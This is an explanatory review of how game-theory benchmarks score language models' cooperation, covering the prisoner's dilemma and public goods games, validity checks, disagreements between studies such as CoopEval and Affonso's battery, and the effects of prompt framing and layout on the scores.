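# Do game-theory benchmark scores predict how AI systems cooperate in real use?

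## What does a cooperation score measure, and what would make it valid?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. For decades, economists and psychologists have used its simplest games in experiments. They give people a small table of payoffs, let them choose, and count how often they cooperate. Since 2023, researchers have run the same games on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and published the counts as measures of how cooperative each model is.

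Interest in cooperation scores has grown because companies now use AI models as agents, programs that take actions on someone's behalf. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, points to a shopping assistant that completes purchases and to marketplaces where AI agents negotiate on both sides. Anyone who gives work to such an agent would want to know beforehand whether it will keep to a deal, avoid depleting a shared resource or exploit a partner. A game score is easy to obtain, but whether it answers these questions depends on how researchers produce it and what they claim it shows.

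### The games

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if all do so. In the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The points below come from *When Trust Collides* (2025), an experiment in which people played against language models. The first number in each cell is the row player's score.

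| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. The other player faces the same payoffs, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because both players would get 3 if they both cooperated.

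All this holds for a one-shot game. In a repeated game, players can reward or punish earlier moves, and how much difference that makes depends on whether they know when the game ends. Suppose both know that it lasts ten rounds. In round ten, there is no later round in which to reward or punish a move, so both should defect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so both should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This reasoning is called backward induction. Human players follow it only loosely. Affonso cites experiments in which cooperation declines over the rounds but is still 10 to 20 per cent in the last one.

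An unknown end removes the final round from which the argument starts. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that another round follows. Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects and from then on always defects, a strategy called grim trigger. Steady cooperation then brings an expected total of

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

while a player who defects at once takes 5 points now and 1 point in every later round, $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$ in total. Cooperation pays at least as well whenever δ is one half or more. At δ = 0.8, the value that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, chose for their repeated games, the comparison with these payoffs is 15 points against 9. Endless mutual defection remains an equilibrium as well, so repetition makes cooperation possible for selfish players without making it inevitable.

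The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whatever each of them put in. A player who contributes $c_i$ ends with

$$10 - c_i + \frac{2}{4}\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).$$

If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 40 doubles to 80 and each player ends with 20, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the pot of 30 doubles to 60 and each player receives 15, so the three contributors end with 15 and the free-rider, who kept 10, ends with 25. The dilemma arises because each point contributed returns only half a point to the contributor but two points to the group as a whole. Since players can contribute any amount from 0 to 10, researchers usually report the average share of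 the endowment that players give. A benchmark that averages this share with prisoner's dilemma choices therefore mixes two slightly different quantities.

### From a game to a number

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so researchers must write the game's payoffs and the history of play into each prompt. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) set out a procedure that later work has largely kept. Each prompt gave the payoffs as a few sentences of rules, added the history of play so far, and asked for a move. Two models each received a prompt and chose without seeing the other's current move. The researchers then added the moves and points to the history and sent the longer prompt for the next round, for ten rounds in all. They labelled the options with the neutral letters J and F because words like "cooperate" might influence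 the answer. Each model could reply with only a single token (a word or piece of a word), and the researchers took whichever of the two letters the model rated as more probable.

Most newer tests let the model write out its reasoning first. Affonso keeps the three-part prompt but draws the letters at random from six pairs and shuffles the order of the options. Earlier, Akata and colleagues had found that several small models of the time chose the top option in more than 95 per cent of cases, whatever it was, and had left those models out of the main experiments. Shuffling stops such a model from looking very cooperative or very selfish by accident, but it also gives the model a cooperation rate of about 50 per cent, which could be mistaken for moderate cooperation.

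Researchers then have to parse the free text and decide how to score an answer that names no option. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ask again up to twice and then record a defection. That rule can only lower the cooperation rate, but they capped its use at 2 per cent of decisions, so it has little effect on their results. If a model often refused to play or rambled, the same rule would make a formatting problem look like selfishness. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, therefore advise testing the parser for accuracy and bias.

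What remains is averaging. The cooperation rate is the share of a player's choices that are the cooperative option, over a stated set of games, rounds and opponents:

$$\text{cooperation rate} = \frac{\text{number of cooperative choices}}{\text{number of all choices}}$$

Some studies, such as *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), compute it round by round. For a whole benchmark it helps to write the same thing as a weighted average,

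$$CR(m) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(m),$$

where $p_k(m)$ is how often model $m$ cooperates in condition $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of all choices that fall under that condition. The model supplies the $p_k$. The designer of the benchmark supplies the weights and the list of conditions, and both can matter a great deal.

A model's cooperation score depends partly on the opponents a benchmark uses. A model that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in round one and then copies its opponent's previous move. Over ten rounds, it cooperates 100 per cent of the time with an opponent that always cooperates and 10 per cent of the time with one that always defects. It therefore scores 55 per cent on a benchmark that uses the two opponents equally often, but 19 per cent on one where nine opponents out of ten are defectors. A model that tosses a coin scores 50 per cent on both, so it ranks below the tit-for-tat model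 on the first benchmark and far above it on the second. Real models can come close to this pattern. In the games that Affonso ran, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 per cent of rounds after its partner cooperated and in 4.5 per cent after its partner defected. A single average of those two figures would mostly reflect how often its partners cooperated.

A cooperation score also depends on the instructions given to the model. Tewolde and colleagues tell each model to maximise its own points, which is standard in game theory and makes defection the correct answer to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A low score under that instruction may reflect obedience and sound reasoning rather than selfishness. Akata and colleagues mainly measured the points a model won as a share of the most it could have won, rather than how often it cooperated. GPT-4 led on that measure in the prisoner's dilemma family,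 with 0.871, largely because it defected so much, which would put it near the bottom of a cooperation ranking.

The length of the game affects a cooperation score through backward induction and through averaging. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) summarises human public goods experiments in which contributions start fairly high and then fall with repetition, so the same people score higher on a first-round average than on a ten-round average. Labels can also have a surprisingly large effect. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models almost always cooperated when the options were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but played an erratic mixture when the same options were labelled "Circle" and "Square".

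These benchmarks started small and have grown quickly. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, by Akata and colleagues, first circulated as a preprint in 2023, with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as players. The journal version, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers 144 two-player games, five models and an experiment with 195 people. Its best-known result, that GPT-4 never cooperated again after one defection by its partner, is now dated, as are the models. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Sun, Wu and colleagues, listed five general benchmarks: GTBench, γ-bench, GameBench, GLEE and TMGBench. Not all of them are about cooperation. GTBench, for example, includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma alongside noughts and crosses, poker and negotiation. Larger and more specialised sets followed in 2026, including the 38 games that Affonso gave to 25 models and the four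 social dilemmas in which Tewolde and colleagues compared arrangements such as contracts and reputation.

### Reliability and validity

A cooperation rate is an exact record of what a model did in a particular set of games, but people who quote one usually mean that the model *is* cooperative. Social scientists call such a quality a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as something that can't be measured directly in the way a person's height can. Using the rate as a measure of cooperativeness therefore requires evidence that connects the two, and this evidence comes in several forms.

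A measurement is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when researchers repeat it under conditions that should not matter. Game theory offers an unusually clean test of this, because multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number changes neither the dominant choices nor the equilibria. Han and colleagues ran this test on five commercial models, using ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original, five languages and 10,000 ten-round games. Cooperation shifted substantially with the scale, and different models often moved in opposite directions. The researchers rightly note that theory strictly predicts no change only for a player that cares about nothing but the stated payoffs, and that their prompts also contained a crime story and a line about personality. Even so, a score meant to measure a stable trait should not depend on the choice of units. They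 conclude that cooperation rates should not count as fixed traits of a model.

Sampling error also limits reliability, and it is easy to underestimate in repeated games. Five ten-round games yield 50 choices, but these are not independent, because one early defection can set off nine more. With a true cooperation rate of 50 per cent, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points if the choices were independent, and about 22 points in the worst case, where each game counts as a single observation. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

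Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of what should be the same trait. If a prisoner's dilemma score captures cooperativeness, then models that score high on it should also give more than other models in public goods games. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of check to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It ranks the models on each benchmark and computes the Spearman correlation between rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Correlations were often weak among safety benchmarks that nominally measure the same concept. In some cases, benchmarks that shared an answer format agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept.

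Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, seems to measure something other than social bias. Its accuracy scores ranked models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do. A cooperation score could go wrong in the same way, by measuring how readily a model identifies the dominant strategy. This is an argument by analogy, and the study excluded every task with more than one turn, which rules out repeated games.

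Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a separately measured behaviour. A researcher might rank ten models by their prisoner's dilemma scores, use the same models as purchasing agents, and compare the ranking with how often each model honours an informal agreement with a supplier. Comparing the scores with those from a second game would not be enough, because both games can leave out the same aspects of cooperation.

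A test result has external validity if it holds in settings outside the test. Suppose models cooperate more in a game when they can see their partner's past record. That finding has external validity if purchasing agents also treat suppliers better when they can see the suppliers' records. One obstacle is that the system tested is seldom the same as the one in use. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and manages its memory. It notes that game studies have typically tested the bare model with a scripted prompt. The same model could cooperate differently depending on whether its harness stores every past dealing with a partner or none.

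Benchmark designers do not often look for this kind of evidence. In the review by Bean and colleagues, about half of the articles included some argument that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31 per cent included a comparison with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

### Three ways a score could track real use

The claim that a score predicts cooperation in deployment, where a model does real tasks with real consequences, can mean three things. It can mean that the *level* is similar, so a model that cooperates 60 per cent of the time in games does so about 60 per cent of the time in deployment. It can mean that the *ranking* is the same, so the more cooperative of two models in games is also the more cooperative in deployment. Or it can mean that the *direction* of change is the same, so a new rule that raises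 cooperation in games also raises it in deployment.

Any one of these can hold without the other two. The invented figures below give cooperation rates for three models, X, Y and Z, in a game and in deployment, before and after the same rule change.

| What carries over | Model | Game, before → after (%) | Deployment, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | X | 60 → 75 | 63 → 55 |
| | Y | 62 → 77 | 61 → 53 |
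| | Z | 64 → 79 | 60 → 52 |
| Ranking only | X | 80 → 90 | 30 → 25 |
| | Y | 50 → 60 | 20 → 15 |
| | Z | 20 → 30 | 10 → 5 |
| Direction only | X | 20 → 35 | 80 → 90 |
| | Y | 40 → 55 | 75 → 85 |
| | Z | 60 → 75 | 70 → 80 |

In the "level only" rows, every model's game score before the change is within 4 points of its cooperation rate in deployment, but the game ranks the models in reverse order, and the rule that raises cooperation in the game lowers it in deployment. In the "ranking only" rows, a buyer who uses the game scores to pick X chooses correctly but would be badly mistaken to expect 80 per cent cooperation in deployment. In the "direction only" rows, the game scores are useless for choosing a model but still correctly predict whether the rule raises or lowers cooperation.

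If the two rates were equal for every model under every condition, the ranking and the direction would also match. In practice, a researcher has at best a rough match under one condition, which doesn't guarantee that either the ranking or the direction will match.

The claims also need different evidence. A claim about level is the hardest to test, or even to state, because it needs a deployment figure in the same unit as the game score. A ten-round prisoner's dilemma has ten choices with two options each, but a purchasing agent's week of work has no agreed number of choices, and people may disagree about which of them were cooperative. A claim about ranking can use any sensible measure of conduct at work, as long as it is the same for all models, but it needs many models. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a game with no predictive value would match their ranking at work one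 time in six. For a claim about direction, a handful of models may be enough, provided that somebody makes the same change in both settings and compares the results with an unchanged control. A single match is weak evidence, because a coin toss would get the direction right half the time.

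## Do different game benchmarks agree about the same models?

If cooperation scores reflect a stable trait, a model that cooperates in one set of games should also cooperate in another. Few models have been tested on more than one published benchmark, and the results for those that have can differ greatly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defects in the one-shot games of one benchmark but cooperates in 69 per cent of its choices in another.

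### Six models in CoopEval

The low result comes from CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They entered six players: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both on a low reasoning setting; Google's Gemini 3 Flash, once with reasoning and once without; GPT-4o, from May 2024; and Qwen3-30B, a small open model from Alibaba. (A model with reasoning switched on works through a problem at length before it answers.)

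The players faced four dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 2 points each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the exploited partner 0. In the public goods game, three players can contribute to a pot, which is multiplied by 1.5. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both sellers receive the lower one, but the cheaper seller gets a $2 bonus and the more expensive one pays a $2 penalty. Each seller therefore has an incentive to undercut the other slightly. If both reason this way, they end up at $2, although each would earn $5 if both named $5.

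Every prompt told the model to maximise its own total points. The actions had neutral labels such as A0 and A1. The model gave a percentage for each action, and the software drew its move from those percentages. In one-shot play, all the recent models defected in nearly every case, most often 100 per cent of the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money in about 80 per cent of cases. Its cooperation may have had little to do with goodwill, because in some examples it worked out that one action was dominant and still submitted a random mixture to "stay unpredictable".

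They then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. To combine the four games, they rescaled the payoffs so that players get 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | One-shot game | 0.072 |
| Reputation, longer record | New partners each round; players see the partner's past moves and those of the partner's earlier partners | 0.227 |
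| Reputation, shorter record | New partners each round; players see only the partner's own past games | 0.321 |
| Repetition | Same partners, with an 80 per cent chance of another round | 0.587 |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator choose for them, under a plan that everyone knows | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 0.801 |

These are payoffs, but in two of the games they convert exactly into cooperation rates. Each cooperative choice in the prisoner's dilemma takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 2, so it adds 1 point to the pair's total whatever the partner does. The average payoff is therefore 1 plus the cooperation rate. In one-shot play the six models averaged 1.097 points, so they cooperated about 10 per cent of the time, and nearly all of that was probably due to GPT-4o. With repetition they averaged 1.770, or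 77 per cent cooperation. The same conversion for the public goods game gives 3 per cent in one-shot play and 33 per cent with repetition. So with the same instruction and the same chance of another round, the six models cooperated more than twice as often in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as in the repeated public goods game.

The conversion works for the group but not for a single model, whose payoff also depends on how its partners play. A model that always defects earns an average of (5 × 1 + 2)/6, or about 1.167 points, against five opponents that always defect and one that cooperates half the time. GPT-5.2 and the non-reasoning Gemini both averaged 1.167 in the one-shot game, and they scored above 1 only because GPT-4o sometimes cooperated.

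Even the order of the models changes from one arrangement to the next. The non-reasoning Gemini earned the most under repetition and contracts, and the least under both versions of reputation. Qwen3-30B came fifth under repetition and first under both versions of reputation. The rank correlation between payoffs is 0.83 for repetition and mediation, but −0.71 for repetition and the version of reputation with the shorter record. With six models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and many of the gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than their margins of error. The results don't support a single ranking of models by how well they do in social dilemmas, though they don't prove that the order reverses either.

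Scores also depend on the mix of players. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. When the games were repeated, the average payoff rose from 0.587 to 0.992, close to full cooperation. Without any arrangement to encourage cooperation, it fell from 0.072 to 0.021 because users abandoned the more cooperative models.

### One model, two opposite scores

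The high figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Affonso's 38-game battery. The model cooperated in 69.0 per cent of choices in the ten cooperation games (95 per cent confidence interval 62.4 to 75.5), so sampling error can't explain the gap. The two tests differ in several ways.

| | CoopEval, one-shot games | Affonso's cooperation games |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Maximise total points | None in the example prompt |
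| Rounds | One | Ten, announced in advance |
| Opponents | Six language models | Fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and "always defect" |
| Form of answer | A percentage for each action | One choice per round |

The opponents can't explain the difference in opening moves, because Sonnet 4.5 made its first move in Affonso's games before seeing any opponent play, and the prompt described the opponent only as another player. It cooperated in 100 per cent of those first rounds.

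After the first round, opponents account for a great deal. Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 88.7 per cent of rounds after its partner cooperated and in 8.8 per cent after its partner defected, and its partners cooperated about 71 per cent of the time. Together with a cooperative first round, those figures reproduce its overall score:

$$\frac{1 + 9\,(0.71 \times 0.887 + 0.29 \times 0.088)}{10} \approx 0.69.$$

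If its partners had cooperated only 30 per cent of the time, the same responses would have given a score of about 39 per cent. The 69 per cent therefore depends heavily on Affonso's choice of fixed strategies.

CoopEval tests the effect of the number of rounds well, because the same models play one-shot and repeated versions of the same games under the same instruction. Across all six models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 10 per cent in the one-shot version to 77 per cent in the repeated one. Sonnet 4.5 was clearly part of that rise, since its own average payoff went from 1.278 to 1.812 points. Repetition alone can turn near-total defection into frequent cooperation, even when the prompt tells the model to care only about its own points. The comparison with Affonso's games is imperfect, because Affonso's players knew when the game would end and CoopEval's didn't.

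Neither study isolates the effect of the instruction to maximise points. Doing so would require a one-shot game without a stated goal, or Affonso's ten rounds with that instruction added. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale. In the last round, a player who wants only points should defect, yet Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated 32.2 per cent of the time. The absence of a goal in the prompt may explain this, but so may the nine rounds of shared history, which a one-shot game lacks.

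Repetition most likely explains much of the gap, but how much the instruction contributes is unknown. Both scores can be accurate for the conditions in which they were measured. To choose between them as a guide to how often Sonnet 4.5 would cooperate as its purchasing agent, a company would first need to establish whether the agent would meet the same suppliers again, what those suppliers were like and what goal its instructions would state.

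### Does reasoning make models selfish?

A similar problem affects the much-discussed claim in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, that models trained to reason at length become free-riders. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups and decided how much to contribute to that group's pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally. Members of one group could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each punishment took 1 token from the sender and 3 from the target. The prompt gave the rules and the history but no goal.

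| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Traditional | 18.71 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Traditional | 14.88 | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Traditional | 14.34 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | Traditional | 13.71 | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.57 | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.07 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.28 | 43.71 |
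| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.24 | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.39 | 39.83 |

Every traditional model contributed more than every reasoning model. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed the most, giving 94 per cent of its tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed the least, giving 27 per cent, and free-rode (contributed 5 tokens or fewer) in 69 per cent of cases. Tewolde and colleagues cite Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed in language models* (2025) as reporting the same trend towards free-riding in reasoning models.

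The split in the table does not show that reasoning causes the free-riding, because Llama 3.3 and o1-mini also differ in training data, size and fine-tuning. The three settings of o3-mini are a better comparison because only the reasoning effort changes. Contributions rose from 9.28 to 12.57 tokens as effort increased, but payoffs fell from 43.71 to 36.95, which is less than the 40 tokens that each agent would earn if nobody contributed. Costly punishment is a probable reason, since the ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 to 0.88. High-effort o3-mini would therefore rank as the most cooperative of the three settings on a benchmark that measures contributions, and last on one that measures payoffs, such as CoopEval.

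In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot games with its reasoning on and with it off, and so did Qwen3-30B, which isn't a reasoning model. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the failure to cooperate isn't confined to reasoning models. They speculate that this is because developers now train all models, including those without a reasoning mode, on text produced by reasoning models. A simpler explanation, at least in part, is that the models were told to maximise points. That instruction could also hide a real effect of reasoning, because cooperation can't fall much lower if nearly every model already defects nearly every time.

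Affonso's games avoid that floor, and they include three pairs of models with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8 per cent of choices without reasoning and 39.3 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent with reasoning. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than its V3, at 36.6 against 31.0 per cent, but these are separately trained models rather than one model with reasoning turned on or off. All three differences are much smaller than the gap between o1-mini and Llama 3.3. The evidence so far supports only the narrow claim that OpenAI's early reasoning models gave less than several traditional models in one public goods game, not the general claim that reasoning makes models selfish.

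The same two studies rank models differently. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini played in both. Llama contributed the most of the three in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, but it cooperated the least in Affonso's games, at 19.9 per cent, compared with 31.0 for DeepSeek-V3 and 50.3 for GPT-4o-mini. Affonso also found that Llama cooperated more often after a partner defected (22.2 per cent) than after a partner cooperated (14.3 per cent). This would make Llama a strange choice for any task that depends on reciprocity, but a buyer couldn't learn that from its near-perfect contribution score.

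GPT-4o's cooperation varied almost as much within a single type of game, the public goods game. It gave 69 per cent of its tokens in the 15-round version without a stated goal, but contributed only about 20 per cent of the time in CoopEval's one-shot version.

### What an average hides

Two benchmarks can also produce the same average from different behaviour. This is clearest in comparisons with human players, because researchers have the individual choices of both people and models.

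Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with models as the players. Each player occupied one point in a network and played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, making the same move against all of them in each round. One network was a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. On the grid, cooperation varied widely across nine open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), and the researchers continued with the closest match to the human data, a version of Meta's Llama 4.

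As a group, the Llama agents behaved much like people, with cooperation falling in the early rounds and then levelling off. Some of that resemblance is due to selection, because the researchers picked this model out of nine for its fit on the grid. Individual behaviour matched less well. On the grid, people cooperated in 36.8 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points between individuals. The model's agents averaged 29.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 6.9 points. Some people cooperated often and others hardly ever, while most of the agents cooperated at similar, moderate rates. The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbours' most recent moves.

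The researchers tried to add variety by replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random. In the fixed networks, this brought the rise and fall of cooperation closer to the human pattern. The agents' responses to their neighbours still did not match those of humans.

The study also included versions in which the connections changed every round, so that players kept meeting new neighbours. In these versions, human cooperation fell from 36.8 to 29.2 per cent on the grid and from 40.5 to 32.2 per cent on the irregular network. The model's cooperation also fell on the grid, from 29.1 to 23.8 per cent, but rose on the irregular network, from 31.4 to 36.1 per cent. The model's results therefore matched the direction of the human change only on the grid.

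*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) found a wider mismatch with five small open models. Its human data came from a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, in which people played 100 rounds. They cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed between rounds. Most of the models did not show this drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, Gemma 7B went from 93 to 88 per cent, and Microsoft's Phi-mini rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

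Phi-mini cooperated about as often as people did across the two versions combined, 39 per cent of the time against 42 per cent. This average hides opposite responses to new partners, which made people cooperate about half as often and the model nearly twice as often.

The design leaves room for other explanations. In the version with changing partners, the model faced an agent without any memory and saw no record of that agent's moves, so the partner's identity was not the only thing that changed. Cooperation was always labelled "Blue", and the prompt always listed it before "Yellow", so Qwen's 100 per cent cooperation rate may reflect only a preference for the first option, which Akata and colleagues found in several small models.

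CoopEval's more capable models reacted to changing partners roughly as people did in these two experiments. All six earned less under reputation, where partners changed every round, than under repetition. A game score might support claims about direction, level or ranking, and these results make the evidence somewhat better for direction than for the other two, though the small models and the irregular network are clear exceptions. Human results vary too. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 trust experiment in which people tended to give more when help passed between strangers than when it went back and forth between the same two players.

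### Scoring the strategies that models write

In all the benchmarks so far, a model chooses one move at a time. Willis and colleagues developed an alternative in which the model writes a complete strategy in advance. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied this method to four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. For each of several prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in prose for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.4 Mini then turned the prose into code, and the coded strategies played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds.

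The payoffs were then used in a simulation of natural selection called a Moran process. Each run started with 12 players, four of each attitude. At each step, one player reproduced, and its copy replaced a randomly chosen player. Players that earned more were more likely to reproduce. The run ended when only one attitude remained. If all attitudes earned the same, each would take over in a third of runs. With the standard prompt, aggressive players took over in 1 to 9 per cent of each model's 500 runs, with Qwen3-Max the lowest and DeepSeek V4 Pro the highest.

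Despite the 1 per cent figure, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies were the most ruthless of the four models', never cooperating with anyone. Its cooperative strategies almost completely stopped cooperating with them, so the aggressors earned only 43 per cent as much as the cooperators and soon died out. GLM-5.1's aggressive strategies cooperated about 30 per cent of the time, which made the attitudes less distinct and let the aggressors earn more. The result measures how well a model's cooperative strategies hold up against its own aggressive ones, which is different from a cooperation rate. It is only weak evidence of whether the model would choose to cooperate, because the prompt tells the model which attitude to write for.

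The method also adds a source of error, because strategies have to be translated into code. In earlier studies each company's own model did the translating, so a model that programmed badly could appear to have a different attitude to cooperation. Zúñiga Bolívar avoided this problem when comparing four models by using one translator for all of them. Comparisons with older results are still unreliable because the translators differed. Cooperative players won most often in 6 of 12 combinations of model and prompt style among the Chinese models, against 9 of 12 in earlier work on Western models. When DeepSeek V4 translated a sample of the strategies, the Chinese figure was also 9 of 12, so the original gap may not mean that Chinese models write less successful cooperators.

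## How much do framing and prompt wording change the score?

Benchmarks can also disagree because they describe the same game in different words. Framing is the story, labels and wording used to present a game without changing its payoffs. People respond to framing, although a player who cared only about the payoffs would ignore it.

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) shows how much a game's name can affect whether people cooperate. American college students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with identical rules and payoffs, but some were told it was the "Wall Street Game" and others that it was the "Community Game". In the first round, about two-thirds of the Community players cooperated, compared with about a third of the Wall Street players. People who knew the students had nominated those most likely to cooperate and those most likely to defect, but these nominations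 did not predict who cooperated. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and predictions by their instructors, gave the same pattern. The people who made the predictions expected the name to matter much less than it did.

In an early test of this, described in a 2024 *Scientific Reports* article, Lorè and Heydari had language models play several two-player games set in different social contexts, such as a meeting between two chief executives or a chat between friends. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the context but was poor at telling the games apart. GPT-4 responded mainly to the payoffs, and Meta's LLaMa-2 responded to both context and payoffs. More recent models are still sensitive to context, and some react just as strongly to the layout of a prompt.

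### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested the effect of prompt layout. Their models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, either against a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat or against a copy of themselves with the same prompt. Each condition had 30 runs. Each prompt gave the model a persona to play, a strategic participant who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona in three layouts: two sentences of prose, a bulleted list and a table.

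When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, it cooperated 76 percentage points less with the list than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A follow-up by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports slightly different figures and tests other prompt changes. In the follow-up, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 98.2 per cent with the prose and 23.0 per cent with the list (95 per cent confidence interval for the gap: 62.0 to 88.3 points). The table below shows changes in cooperation, in percentage points, when each model played against a copy of itself. Italic figures are not statistically significant.

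| Change of prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: prose → list | −77.7 | −1.3 | −35.7 | −75.2 |
| Persona: prose → table | −14.3 | −7.7 | −36.0 | *−1.2* |
| Game: standard → moralised | *+0.8* | +2.2 | *−9.0* | +19.3 |
| Game: standard → risk | +3.3 | −6.7 | *−7.5* | *+4.7* |
| Past moves: table → narrative | *+0.2* | *+0.5* | *+9.0* | −6.2 |

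The three personas don't match word for word. In the prose, "staying competitive" comes at the end of a sentence, while the list has a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive. This difference can't by itself explain why the list made GPT-5.2 less cooperative, because the table contains the same four phrases as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 97 per cent of the time with the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated equally rarely with the list and the table, so the wording could explain its behaviour.

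The effect of the format also depended on the opponent. Against a player that always cooperates, a model earns 3 points per round if it cooperates and 5 if it defects. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose, the largest gap possible, so it must have cooperated in practically every round with the prose and defected in practically every round with the table. With the list it earned 1.46 points less per round than with the table, so it defected in about 27 per cent of rounds. When it played a copy of itself, however, it cooperated almost always with the table. A benchmark that used only the copy as an opponent would therefore show more cooperation with the table than with the list, while one that used only the player that always cooperates would show less.

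The prompts also described the two opponents differently, one as following a fixed policy and the other as a model "with the same prompt framing". The second description could itself encourage cooperation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the two players were, as a percentage. The researchers then replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and adjusted the figure to match, so that 80 per cent similar became 20 per cent different. The models cooperated less with this wording, although the information was the same.

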